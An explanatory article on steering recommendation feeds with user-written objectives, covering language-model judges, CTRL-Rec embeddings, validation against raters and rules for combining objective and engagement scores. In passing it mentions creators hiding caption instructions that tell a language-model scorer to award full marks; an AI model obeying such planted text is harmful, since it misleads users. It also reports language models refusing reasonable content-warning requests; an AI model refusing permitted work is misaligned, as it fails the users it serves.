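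In one study, 400 people first wrote their own description of a feed. Some then had an interview with a language model, which asked about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities that would make a post useful or unwelcome. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed that came from the interview, 29% preferred the one from their original description, and 23% had no preference. Other participants received similar guidance but wrote a new description without an interview, and their preferences split almost evenly. The same system ranked the posts in every case, so the interview seems to have helped by improving the description. The description matters because even a perfect ranking system can't apply a condition that the user never mentioned.

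For some objectives, the judge also needs information about the user. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) proposes having a language model condense a person's past ratings into a short profile, which the judge reads alongside each item. In an experiment with podcast listeners, *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that a judge with a profile was better at choosing between two recommenders than a judge with the raw listening history. For someone who wants to see views that differ from their own, the profile would have to include their current views, which many people would not want a platform to record.

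The main practical problem is the time and computation that scoring requires. *Alexandria* takes five to ten seconds to collect and rank about 70 posts, though much of that is spent waiting for X to supply them. A language model could reasonably judge the few hundred candidates left after retrieval, but not the millions of items available before it.

A method that needs less computation uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The platform computes one for the request and one for each item, then ranks the items by how similar their embeddings are to the request's. In *SteerEval*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a serious problem with this method. They edited written profiles of film viewers to ask for more or less of something, such as mystery films or films in which a dog dies. Each test ranked 100 films, half of which matched the topic. They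 compared every matching film with every non-matching one and measured how often the matching film ranked higher.

| Method | Change after asking for more | Change after asking for less |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model scoring | +4.8 points | −2.7 points |
| Embedding similarity | +6.4 points | +4.7 points |

With embeddings, asking for fewer films of a certain kind moved them up the list, probably because "does not want mystery films" is still a sentence about mystery films, so its embedding is close to theirs. The language model moved them down, but only slightly.

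### How CTRL-Rec makes judging cheap

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, combined the two approaches by training embeddings to imitate a language model's ratings. Their system, CTRL-Rec, adds one term to an ordinary ranking score:

ranking score = engagement score + w × v(u, i, r)

Here v is the objective score, an estimate of how satisfied user u would be with item i given request r, and w is its weight. The difficulty is computing v quickly for every item.

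To get requests to learn from, the researchers took users from MovieLens, a public collection of about 32 million film ratings, and had a language model write requests those users might make. The requests covered ten types, including passing moods, lasting rules, wishes to develop new tastes, comparisons with other films, and logical conditions such as "horror from the 1990s but not zombies".

They then paired requests with randomly chosen films and had a second language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rate how well each pair matched from 1 to 5. To get finer labels than whole numbers, they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If it gave a 10% probability to 3, 60% to 4 and 30% to 5, the label would be 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. This produced 220,000 training examples.

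Finally, they trained two embedding models, f for requests and g for items, so that multiplying their outputs would approximate these labels:

v(u, i, r) ≈ f(u, r) · g(i)

The dot means the system multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. In this invented example, each list has only three numbers, and the request "help me understand other views" becomes (0.8, 0.6, −0.7).

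| Post | Item embedding | Calculation | Objective score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taunt | (0.1, 0.5, 0.9) | 0.08 + 0.30 − 0.63 | −0.25 |
| Shopkeeper's explanation | (0.8, 0.9, 0.1) | 0.64 + 0.54 − 0.07 | 1.11 |
| Repair guide | (0.6, 0.0, 0.0) | 0.48 + 0.00 − 0.00 | 0.48 |

The three numbers might stand for careful explanation, unfamiliar opinion and hostility, though numbers in real embeddings rarely have such clear meanings.

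Because g(i) doesn't depend on the request, the platform can compute it for every item in advance. For each new request, the system computes one embedding, f(u, r), and multiplies it by the stored item embeddings. For ten million items, direct judging would take ten million runs of a large language model, while CTRL-Rec needs one embedding and ten million short multiplications. Carroll and colleagues estimate that with 1,000 simultaneous requests, CTRL-Rec would be at least 100 million times more efficient than direct judging. It takes little enough computation to use during retrieval, so a request can bring in items that the engagement system would never have selected.

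To make this saving, CTRL-Rec has to summarise each item before any request arrives, so it may lose an unusual detail that a user later mentions. A language model that reads the request and the item together can look for that detail. CTRL-Rec's training labels also measure how well a film matches a request, so someone who wanted "other views" would probably have to say what their own views were.

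### Steering one person's feed towards another's

To test how far requests could move a feed, Carroll and colleagues picked pairs of MovieLens users and tried to make the first user's top ten recommendations resemble the second user's. One method used only genre and decade filters, in combinations chosen by a search procedure. The other also used requests from a language model, which compared the current list with the target before writing each request. The model could revise its request for up to three rounds, and the researchers kept the best result.

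They measured the distance between the two lists by averaging the embeddings of the films in each. The filters alone removed much of this distance. Adding requests removed about 45% of the remaining distance for the pairs that began far apart and about 30% for the closest pairs. Overlap in titles also generally increased, with an exception among the distant pairs.

Real users would probably do worse, because the simulated user had access to the exact target list. Someone who wants to broaden their taste has no such list. The test is therefore better evidence of what the system can recommend than of the results people will get when they use it.

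### The study of Letterboxd users

Carroll and colleagues also recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site for rating films. Each spent eight minutes looking for films using only genre and decade filters, and eight minutes using the same filters plus CTRL-Rec, in varying order. The recommendations drew on each user's past ratings.

| Measure | With CTRL-Rec | Filters only | Statistically significant? |
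|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of control, out of 7 | 5.4 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Ease of expressing preferences, out of 7 | 6.2 | 3.2 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with recommendations, out of 7 | 5.7 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Effort, out of 7 | 3.6 | 3.4 | No |
| Share of recommended films liked | 16% | 14% | No |
| Share of recommended films already seen | 5% | 15% | Yes |

People found it easier to say what they wanted. Several asked for films by mood or by comparison with their favourites, which genre filters can't express. One participant was deliberately vague because she didn't want "exactly what I want".

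The CTRL-Rec study can't establish that engagement didn't fall, although Carroll and colleagues conclude that the system improved satisfaction "without reducing engagement". A non-significant difference among 19 people is compatible with a real rise, no change or a substantial fall. To show that engagement is unharmed, a platform would have to decide how large a loss it could accept and run a test big enough to rule out a larger one. A "like" in this study was also just a press of a button marked "Interested" during a short session, so it doesn't show whether people would watch more films or return the next week.

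The study also provides little evidence about balancing requests and engagement evenly, because it gave the request a weight of 0.995. The system combined each film's rank by request with its rank by engagement. If the weights add up to 1, engagement had a weight of only 0.005, so a film had to rank 199 places higher on engagement to make up for ranking one place lower on the request. In a catalogue of about 87,000 films, engagement could still separate films that matched a request almost equally well, but the request dominated. The results may also not generalize to other users and content, because participants were mostly young film enthusiasts and language models can judge well-known films more easily than a stranger's new post.

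### Checking scores against human raters

An imitation model can closely match the language model it imitates and still predict users' opinions poorly. If its scores correlate at 0.8 with the language model's ratings, and those ratings correlate at 0.5 with users' opinions, its scores will correlate at only about 0.4 with users' opinions, assuming the two sets of errors are unrelated. A platform therefore has to compare the imitation model's scores with human judgments.

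For a fixed attribute, the usual way to test a model is to give several people a definition, have them rate a sample of posts, and compare the model's ratings with their average. The model's error is then compared with how far one person's ratings are from the average of the others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did this with more than 4,500 posts and found that GPT-4o's average error was 0.95 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.07 for an individual.

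Matching the average rating can hide disagreement between readers. If one reader gives a post 5 for humility and another gives it 1, a model that answers 3 matches the average exactly but is wrong by two points for both readers. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), the source of those ratings, instead compared models with individuals. It collected judgments from 1,079 Americans and measured how similarly two raters ordered the 19 values within the same post.

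| Compared with an individual rater | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts that raters agreed about | 0.294 |
| The trained model adjusted for the individual | 0.334 |

All these correlations are low, partly because most values are absent from most posts, so small changes reorder the list. Comparing the rows is more useful. Training on just 600 posts accounted for most of the improvement. The personal adjustment added less and required each person to answer 25 questions, which is a lot for people who rarely change their settings. Newer models may well outperform GPT-4o, but readers will still disagree with each other.

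### Checking scores against the user's own later judgment

Raters can judge whether a post explains an opposing view clearly, but only the user can say whether it helped them, because they may have already heard the argument many times. The podcast study compared a language model's judgments with those of users by collecting 277 ratings from 47 listeners. The model had approved 17% of the episodes even though the listeners didn't think they fitted the chosen objective.

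A platform could run a similar check on a feed by showing each user a few items with low, middling and high objective scores, including some they wouldn't normally see, and later asking, "Did this help you understand a view you don't share?" Collecting some of the answers the next day would help separate understanding from a pleasant first impression. The people asking and answering shouldn't see the scores. The results in the table are invented.

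| Objective score | English posts: "yes" | Spanish posts: "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 22% |
| Middle | 34% | 27% |
| High | 58% | 31% |

The score separates helpful posts from unhelpful ones well in English but barely does in Spanish, so the platform should improve the scorer for Spanish or give its score less weight there. The platform should also check whether the score predicts these answers better than engagement does, because otherwise it adds nothing to the ranking.

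User behaviour is a poor substitute for these questions. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (2026) trains a language-model judge to predict whether users will engage with a row of recommendations. That is sensible for forecasting engagement, but a score for the user's chosen objective, if trained this way, would learn from the same misleading clicks it is meant to correct for.

### Misread requests and uneven accuracy

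Some scoring errors come from the wording of the request. "Other views", for example, could mean those of political opponents, people in other countries or experts who disagree about diet. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists ambiguous requests and sensitivity to wording among the new problems that language-based control brings. A simple test is to write the same request in ten ways and compare the scores. If "show me people I disagree with" and "help me understand other views" produce very different feeds, the platform should find out whether users mean different things by them or the scorer is reacting to the wording. It should also test "less" and "never" separately from "more", since the *SteerEval* results show that a system can handle one type of request and fail at the other.

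A language model may also refuse a reasonable request. Zhou and colleagues began with 128 content warnings common enough to test, but kept only 75 after removing those that language models misinterpreted or rejected, probably because of their safety rules. A system that won't process descriptions of distressing scenes would poorly serve people who ask to avoid such scenes.

Accuracy also varies with the task. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) found that an untrained language-model judge agreed with human annotators 87% of the time on item tags, 68% on users' interests and 57% on explanations of recommendations. Topics are probably among the easiest qualities to judge. Meta's *CLEAR* (2026), which handles interests that users type in, reports topicality of 87.2%, as judged independently, but a platform shouldn't expect the same accuracy when scoring items for calm or understanding. Zhou and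 colleagues also found that models often lacked the knowledge to handle niche subjects.

Little is known about how well the value scores work across languages. Epstein and colleagues used only English posts and American raters. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also recruited only Americans, and they warn that language models may favour values more prominent in Western countries. A score for "respect" that works for Americans could easily misjudge a polite post in Japanese, so a platform should use local raters and publish results for each language instead of one overall figure.

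### Creators who write for the scorer

Once a score affects how many people see a post, creators have a reason to raise that score. The experiments above all re-ranked existing posts and films, so creators had no chance to respond, and the accuracy figures come from material that nobody had made to score well.

Someone who learns that a platform rewards "understanding other views" could open every attack with "I used to disagree, but I listened to both sides". Constructive comments in the Jigsaw study tended to be longer than the rest, and some readers found them exhausting. A scorer that treats length as a sign of care would therefore encourage padding. A creator might even hide an instruction in a caption telling the language model to give the post full marks.

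Scorers that read only descriptions are especially easy to mislead. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026) uses a language model to judge items from text such as titles, attributes and short descriptions. On a video platform, creators write much of that text themselves. A video titled "A fair look at both sides" may be full of insults, so the scorer should use the transcript as well as the title.

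Private requests in a user's own words are harder to game than a popular menu option such as "learning", which gives all creators the same target, because the requests vary and creators can't see them. The platform can watch for gaming by sending a fresh random sample of its highest-scoring posts to human raters every month. If scores keep rising but the human ratings don't, creators have probably learned to imitate the signs of quality. The platform can then retrain the scorer on the posts that fooled it, and give its scores less weight in the meantime.

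## Combining the chosen objective with engagement in one ranking

Once every candidate has an objective score and a predicted engagement score, the platform needs a rule that turns the two into one order. Suppose a user has chosen learning, and these four posts are competing for places in the feed:

| Post | Predicted engagement | Objective score |
|---|---|---|
| A: a quarrel between two celebrities | 0.9 | 0.1 |
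| B: a funny clip of a failed experiment | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| C: a short explanation of how bridges stand up | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| D: an hour-long engineering lecture | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Ranking by engagement gives A, B, C, D, and ranking by the objective gives D, C, B, A. The two rankings are rarely exact opposites in practice, but this example makes it easy to see how the rules differ.

### Six rules for the same four posts

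| Rule | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Equal weights | C, D, B, A |
| Blended ranks | Equal weights | Four-way tie |
| Multiplication | Equal weights | C, B, D, A |
| Minimum threshold | Objective score of at least 0.5 | C, D |
| Reserved places | Two places, one for each score | A, D |
| Most engagement above a floor | Two places, mean objective score of at least 0.55 | B, C |

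The weighted sum is the most common rule in deployed systems, according to Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*. With w as the weight on the objective, it is:

combined score = (1 − w) × engagement + w × objective score

| Objective weight | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.575 | 0.45 | A, B, C, D |
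| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 | C, D, B, A |
| 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.725 | 0.75 | D, C, B, A |

Two posts swap places when w equals the gap between their engagement scores divided by the sum of their engagement and objective gaps. For B and C, that is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.33. Five of the six pairs swap between 0.33 and 0.44, and the last pair swaps at 0.67. A user who moved a slider from 0 to 0.3 would see no change, but moving it on to 0.45 would reverse almost the whole order. With hundreds of candidates, the changes are more gradual but can still be uneven.

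Blending ranks means averaging each post's positions in the two lists. A is first for engagement and fourth for the objective, so with equal weights its average is 2.5, as is every other post's. Any objective weight below 0.5 gives the order A, B, C, D, and any weight above it gives D, C, B, A. No weight produces the compromise of putting C first, because ranks leave out the size of the gaps between scores. C is nearly as good for learning as D and much more engaging, but its rank is one place below D's for learning and one place above it for engagement. Ignoring gaps helps when the scores are on different scales or contain extreme values, and Carroll and colleagues found that blending ranks worked better than blending raw scores in CTRL-Rec.

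Multiplying the scores makes sense when a post needs both qualities to be useful. If the engagement score is the chance that someone opens a post, and the objective score is how much they learn after opening it, the product is the expected learning from showing the post. C scores 0.40, B 0.28, D 0.27 and A 0.09. The lecture ranks below the funny clip because so few people would open it.

A platform can still set a weight by using powers:

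combined score = engagement^(1 − w) × objective score^w

At w = 0.25 the order is B, C, A, D, whereas the weighted sum ranks A first at the same weight. A score near zero greatly reduces the product, so one bad scoring error can push a good post far down the ranking. The rule also requires positive scores, which some scoring methods described earlier don't produce.

A minimum threshold removes posts that score too low on one measure and ranks the rest by the other. It is simple to explain, but with a threshold of 0.5, a post that scores 0.49 is removed while one that scores 0.51 is not penalized at all. The result also depends on which measure is used to filter. Keeping the best half by objective and then ranking by engagement gives C, D. Keeping the best half by engagement and then ranking by objective gives B, A, which includes the celebrity quarrel and leaves out the two posts that teach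 the most.

Reserved places, which Instagram also uses, guarantee that the user's choice has a visible effect. Here, though, they select A and D, a worse pair than B and C. Both pairs have a total engagement of 1.2, but the mean objective score is 0.5 for A and D and 0.6 for B and C. Filling each place with the best post on one measure overlooks posts that are fairly good on both.

Jannach's survey *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* suggests that researchers usually take a list ranked for accuracy and re-rank it for a second goal. Several of these rules can work that way, so a platform could add a chosen objective without rebuilding its engagement models.

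### Why a floor implies a weight

The last rule in the table sets a floor, a minimum average objective score for the feed, and then looks for as much engagement as possible. There are six possible pairs:

| Pair | Total engagement | Mean objective score |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| A and C | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| A and D | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| B and C | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| B and D | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| C and D | 0.8 | 0.85 |

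Three pairs reach a floor of 0.55, and of these, B and C have the highest predicted engagement. Without the floor, the platform would have shown A and B, so the floor lowers predicted engagement by 25%, from 1.6 to 1.2.

A weighted sum picks the same pair if the objective weight is between 0.40 and 0.44. To see why, it helps to write the sum in a slightly different form:

combined score = engagement + λ × objective score, where λ = w ÷ (1 − w)

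Here λ, a Lagrange multiplier, is the amount of engagement the platform is willing to give up for one more unit of objective score. If λ is below 0.67, the top two posts' average objective score falls below the floor. If λ is above 0.80, the platform shows C and D and gives up more engagement than the floor requires. A platform can therefore enforce a floor with a weighted sum by raising λ until the average objective score reaches the floor.

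As the floor rises, each additional unit of objective score requires giving up more engagement. Moving from A and B to A and C loses 0.50 of engagement per unit of objective score gained, moving on to B and C loses 0.67, and moving from there to C and D loses 0.80. The improvements that lose the least engagement per unit come first, as they did when Twitch-style spending weights fell in the earlier revenue example.

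Some floors have no matching weight. With a floor of 0.62, the best pair is B and D, but no weight selects it, because as the weight changes, the selected pair switches directly from B and C to C and D. Jeunen and colleagues note that a weighted sum can reach every efficient compromise only when the boundary of possible results has no dents. B and D lie in a dent. In a long feed, the dents are usually small enough to ignore.

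Floors and fixed weights also respond differently when the supply of posts changes. Suppose A were an engaging documentary with an objective score of 0.8. A and B would then average 0.6, meeting the floor with no loss of engagement. A fixed weight of 0.42 would select A and C instead, giving up 0.2 of engagement for learning that the floor didn't require. On a day with few good posts, a fixed weight would produce a feed with little to learn from, while a floor would give up more and more engagement to reach its minimum. A floor of 0.9 would be impossible to meet with these four posts.

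YouTube has automated this adjustment. The system that Wu and colleagues describe ranks videos to maximise long-term satisfaction while keeping several secondary objectives above minimum levels. It occasionally moves a random video to the top of the list, records the result, and uses these records to check how closely the combined score tracks each secondary objective. If the score doesn't track an objective closely enough, the system raises that objective's weight while changing the main ranking as little as possible. With only one secondary objective, the weight is zero if the ranking already meets the minimum, and otherwise just large enough to meet it.

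The floors apply to these correlations, so they control the real outcomes only indirectly, but they still made the system much more stable. The same change to the model's architecture moved one secondary objective by 13.15% before YouTube introduced the floors and by 1.46% afterwards. This stability matters for user control, since someone who asked for more learning shouldn't lose it when engineers install a better click predictor.

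### Why 50% is rarely half

A weight of 50% gives two scores equal influence only if they vary by similar amounts. Suppose the platform's engagement model predicts the chance of a reply, and the four posts score 0.09, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03, each a tenth of its earlier score. Equal weights now rank the posts D, C, B, A, the same order as the objective alone, because a 50% weight on the objective has the same effect as a 91% weight on the original scale.

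The average level of a score doesn't affect the ranking. If every candidate has an objective score between 0.70 and 0.72, the objective adds about 0.35 to each post at a 50% weight and barely changes the order.

Even in the original example, a nominal 50% weight gives the objective about 59% of the influence, because its four scores have a standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.22 for engagement. A platform can correct this by subtracting the average from each set of scores and dividing by the standard deviation before combining them. Equal weights then produce the ranking C, B, A, D, and the lecture drops from second place to last.

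The platform also has to decide which posts to use for the average and standard deviation. If it uses only the candidates for the current request, the best of a bad set will score highly. A reference sample from the past month avoids this, but then the objective will have less influence when the current candidates score similarly on it. Ranks have the same problem as averages within one request. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides each video's rank by the number of candidates, so that third out of four becomes 0.75. This makes lists of different lengths comparable, but first place in a poor list still looks as good as first place in a strong one.

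### A term in the sum or the target for every weight

An overarching objective such as learning can be one term in the sum, as in the examples so far, where a post gains points if the scorer rates it as educational. It can also be the target the platform uses to set every other weight. The platform would then measure how much people learn over a week or a month, and choose the weights on likes, replies, watch time and everything else to increase it. If people who bookmark posts tend to learn more from their feeds, bookmarks might get a large weight, while clicks would keep whatever weight turned out to help people learn.

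Jeunen and colleagues developed multivariate policy learning, a way to combine a chosen objective with engagement in one ranking, at the social media company ShareChat. Their ranking combines predictions of nine behaviours, such as liking, sharing and viewing. The method learns how much weight to give each prediction, using a target chosen by the platform, called the "North Star", such as long-term growth.

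Even with only five possible values for each of nine weights, there are nearly two million combinations, too many to test each one and keep the best. The researchers instead varied the weights at random for 4.5 million users over three weeks and recorded what those users did.

They then estimated how weights that nobody had tested would perform. In a simple case, suppose 80% of users had a reply weight of 5 and 20% had a reply weight of 2. To estimate what would happen if everyone had 2, the platform can count each user in the second group five times. With nine continuously varying weights, almost nobody has the exact combination being estimated, so the method counts users with similar weights more heavily. A broad definition of "similar" includes more people but blurs the differences between combinations.

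The random weights should therefore cluster around the current ones. If a platform draws eight weights uniformly from a range, all eight fall in the middle four-fifths of the range only about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). Most of the data would then describe combinations with at least one extreme value, which the platform is unlikely to adopt. Drawing the weights from a bell curve avoids many of these combinations.

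An estimate based on only a few users can look excellent by chance, so the method chooses the weights with the best pessimistic estimate, taken from the low end of the margin of error. For example, it would choose a combination with an estimated gain of 1%, give or take 0.5, over one with a gain of 2%, give or take 3, because the second could plausibly do harm. Jeunen and colleagues also corrected the usual margins of error, which are too narrow when few users have weights near the combination being assessed.

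Retention proved too noisy to use directly, even with millions of users. The margin of error included implausible increases of up to 300%. The researchers replaced it with a "learnt reward", a mixture of more sensitive measures that past experiments had linked to the North Star. They then tested the resulting weights on two video platforms for two weeks each. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals.

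| Measure | Platform A, 6.4 million users | Platform B, 10 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt reward | +0.04% to +0.27% | +0.03% to +0.51% |
| Retention | −0.05% to +0.07% | +0.01% to +0.25% |
| Time on platform | −0.07% to +0.34% | +0.08% to +1.14% |
| Heavy users | +0.07% to +0.30% | −0.07% to +0.51% |

On platform A, the substitute measure clearly improved, but next-day retention may not have changed. The method can find weights that raise a chosen measure, but the platform still has to choose a measure that reflects its actual goal.

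YouTube's Learned Ranking Function also starts from a target, but it learns a ranking function instead of a fixed set of weights. A small model takes predictions of short-term behaviour and learns how much they matter to later satisfaction. Wu and colleagues also tested a version that assumed leaving a page without clicking had no value. Satisfaction from recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%, because people who leave one page often find something better on another. A target that covers only part of a person's experience can therefore make the overall experience worse.

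Kuaishou's system, which He and colleagues describe, drops the formula altogether. Fixed weights suit some people badly because users show satisfaction in different ways. New users follow creators at more than twice the rate of the most active users, and people tend to show enjoyment of films by watching longer and of music by liking or saving it. The system processes all the candidates for a request together and learns from comparisons. A video that someone both liked and shared should rank above one they only liked, which should rank above one they ignored. The system increased time in the app by 1.39% and a seven-day measure of user activity by 0.196%.

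A system like this has no weights for a user to adjust. He and colleagues acknowledge that hand-made formulas are easier to interpret and change. A platform could keep both advantages by using a learned model to produce one engagement score and combining that score with the chosen objective in a simple sum.

### Letting each user pick the target

At ShareChat and YouTube, the company picks the target. Neither paper tests extending its method to let each user pick. The nearest precedent is ShareChat's test on platform B, which used separate learned weights for different feeds in the app. A platform could similarly learn one set of weights for users who choose learning and another for users who choose calm.

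To find the best weights for each objective, a platform would need a way to measure success, such as asking people at the end of a week whether they had learned anything useful. It would also need to vary the weights randomly among people who had chosen that objective, because the best weights for learning may differ from the best weights for everyone. Finally, it would need many answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of people who say yes, a platform needs about 40,000 answers in each of two groups. At Kuaishou's survey rate of less than one answer per 10,000 views, collecting those 80,000 answers would take more than 800 million views.

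People who have chosen an objective might be more willing to answer questions about it. If 200,000 of them received one question and 40% replied, the platform would have its 80,000 answers within a week. That would only be enough to compare two settings, and learning nine weights would take far more. No one person could supply enough answers, so everyone with the same objective would have to share a set of weights, perhaps with small personal adjustments.

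The platform would also be tempted to use a more plentiful substitute, as ShareChat did with retention. For learning, it might use time spent on educational videos. It would have to check that the substitute predicts people's answers about learning, because otherwise it would be maximising watch time again.

Treating the objective as one term is much more practical for now. It needs only a score for each post, it works from the first day, and the user can see which posts it promotes. Using the objective as the target makes sense for a few popular objectives with enough users to support the experiments.

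### Why the most faithful signal may deserve less weight

Even if a platform knows which signal best reflects what a user values, giving that signal the most weight can be a mistake. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023) show why in *Choosing the Right Weights*, which considers three properties of a signal: value-faithfulness, noise and strategy-robustness.

Value-faithfulness is how much more likely a user is to take an action on a post they value than on one they value less. People may click on both good and bad posts but press "like" mainly on good ones, so likes are more faithful than clicks. Noise is random error in the platform's prediction of the action, which tends to be larger for rare actions because there is less data. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for creators to manipulate the action.

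In their model, two posts compete for the top place, and the user benefits if the better one wins. When the errors in different signals are independent, the best weight on each signal is proportional to:

value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the noise

In the invented example below, the better post's predicted survey answer is 0.6 higher on average, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.9. Its predicted click score is only 0.3 higher, but the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.3.

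| Method | Weight on survey answer | Weight on click | Better post ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answer only | 100% | 0% | 68% |
| In proportion to faithfulness | 67% | 33% | 72% |
| Click only | 0% | 100% | 76% |
| Faithfulness divided by variance | 18% | 82% | 80% |

The survey answer is twice as faithful, but its noise has nine times the variance, so its best weight is less than a fifth of the total. Including it still raises the success rate from 76% to 80%. If more data halved the noise in the survey predictions, their best weight would rise to 47%. A platform that wants to rely more on what users say should therefore collect more answers and improve its predictions, as well as increasing the weight.

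The result applies to random errors, which partly cancel out when a platform combines signals, but not to consistent ones. If clicks consistently favoured misleading posts, more data would only make the platform more certain of the wrong prediction, and the clicks' faithfulness would be low or negative. Faithfulness also depends on the chosen objective, so clicks could be a good guide for someone who wants to be entertained but a poor one for someone who wants to learn.

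Creators try to raise their scores by manipulating the signals. In the model, two creators with the same costs put equal effort into this, so their efforts cancel out and the better post is as likely to win as it would be without manipulation. The best weights for users therefore don't depend on how easy a signal is to manipulate. But creators are worse off because they have to keep up with one another, so they benefit when the platform gives more weight to signals that are hard to fake.

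That reassuring result for users depends on assumptions that may not hold. If an unscrupulous creator can write misleading headlines more easily than an honest one, their efforts won't cancel out. Milli and colleagues also assume that effort doesn't change a post's value, but time spent on a clickbait title could have gone into a better article, or creators might respond to a good signal by improving their work. A platform should therefore be cautious about giving a large weight to a signal that is easy to fake.

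The researchers applied the formula to six reactions (like, love, haha, wow, sorry and angry) in data on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They treated "love" as a sign that a user valued a link, and measured the faithfulness of the other reactions by how closely they correlated with "love". They then set the weights using one month of 2017 data and ranked the next month's popular links.

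Weights based on faithfulness alone gave the most influence to "love" and "like". Weights that also accounted for noise emphasized "love" and "wow". These produced more value, by the researchers' measure, than either the faithfulness-only weights or Facebook's weights at the time, which counted every emoji reaction as five likes. The resulting ranking also contained less misinformation and more links from high-quality websites, although the weights weren't chosen for either purpose.

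This test re-ranked old links, so nobody saw the new order and no creators could respond to it. "Love" is also a questionable definition of value, because people can love something flattering but false. The comparison between the two sets of researchers' weights is more convincing, because both used the same definition and differed only in whether they allowed for noise.

### Mixing two rankings of job vacancies

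Much of the evidence on combining rankings comes from companies that mainly measure engagement. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) instead reports two field experiments with the French public employment service. One ranking measured how well each vacancy matched what a job seeker had asked for, including occupation, skills, distance and wage. The other used a model trained on past hires to predict which vacancy would lead to a hire. This second ranking predicts hires rather than engagement, but the problem of combining a stated preference with a prediction is the same.

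The rankings had very little in common. On average, the vacancy most likely to lead to a hire ranked 2,027th by a person's stated preferences, and the vacancy that best matched those preferences ranked 4,403rd by likelihood of a hire.

In March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 18,947 job seekers to lists of ten vacancies. Some lists used only one ranking, while others kept the top quarter, half or three-quarters of a pool of vacancies by hiring prospects and re-ranked them by stated preference. The lists that kept the top half got the highest ratings and the most clicks. People clicked on 4.2% of vacancies in the preference-only lists, and on about 15% more vacancies in the lists that kept the top half.

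The mixture's advantage over the hiring-only list was much smaller, so the experiment is better evidence against using stated preferences alone than for that exact mixture. Applications were rare, and the recommendations led to only three recorded hires, too few to compare.

Bied and colleagues also worked out what the best ranking should be in theory. A vacancy helps someone only if they apply, get the job and are better off with it, so its value is a product:

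value = chance of being hired after applying × chance of applying × average benefit when the person applies and gets the job

People apply when a job seems worth the effort, so a higher chance of applying also suggests a larger benefit. Under the researchers' assumptions about how tastes vary, the formula becomes p × −ln(1 − a), apart from a constant, where p is the chance of being hired after applying and a is the chance of applying. Suppose one job has p = 0.06 and a = 0.10, and another has p = 0.02 and a = 0.30. Each has a 0.6% chance of leading to a hire, but the second is worth about 13% more because it seems to suit the person better. When a is very small, −ln(1 − a) is close to a, so ranking by the chance of a hire, p × a, comes close to the best order.

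The second experiment, in June 2023, compared six systems among 30,973 job seekers. One new system predicted applications. Another predicted hires, using each person's stated preferences and the predicted applications as inputs. Both got about twice as many applications per recommendation as the preference-only list. An equal mix of the new hire-prediction system and the preference ranking got fewer applications per recommendation than either new system. It had about three times the hiring rate of the preference-only list, but that rate was tiny and the difference was only weakly significant.

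Feeding preferences into a model may therefore work better than mixing two finished rankings, because the model can learn when each preference matters. The researchers also estimated that the value of the improved hiring system was close to the theoretical best. Their estimate relies on their own model of how people search for work and on the scores of the systems being compared. The participants were also people who had chosen to open an emailed list, and in the first experiment fewer than one in five of those invited did so.

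The job experiments support using multiplication in a learning feed, because a lecture that nobody opens is as useless as a perfect job that nobody can get. A platform should multiply a post's estimated usefulness by the chance that someone will open and follow it, since the post can't be useful otherwise. It should leave out the chance of an angry reply, because a post can be useful without one.

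### Who should set the weight

On most platforms, employees choose the weights using experiments, surveys and their own judgement. They know how the scores behave, including details such as the standard deviation of an objective score, which users have no reason to know. But only users know how much they want to learn on a given evening.

MySky, an independent feed on Bluesky, lets users set the balance themselves. Stray (2026) reported in *GreenEarth is now MySky* that the feed had more than 60,000 daily users by late August. The research project behind it is based at the University of California, Berkeley, and Georgetown University.

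MySky gives every post two scores. One predicts whether the user will like, share or comment on it. The other estimates how constructive it is. AT Protocol's *MySky* (2026) explains constructiveness in terms of reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity, respect and attempts to communicate across differences. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026) points out that anger and strong disagreement can count as constructive if they help people relate to one another.

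Two sliders, "Engaging" and "Constructive", both start at 0.50. Users who turn the constructive slider down get something closer to an ordinary engagement feed, and those who turn the engaging slider down get a feed ranked mainly by the character of the posts. There is also a slider for politics. A screenshot in DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, shows further sliders for where posts come from:

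| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Accounts the user follows | 30% |
| Posts liked by those accounts | 20% |
| Authors and topics the user has liked | 25% |
| Popular posts | 25% |

Raising one source lowers the others, so users can see the tradeoff. The source sliders also influence how much the objective changes the ranking, because a high weight on constructive posts can have little effect if the chosen sources contain hardly any.

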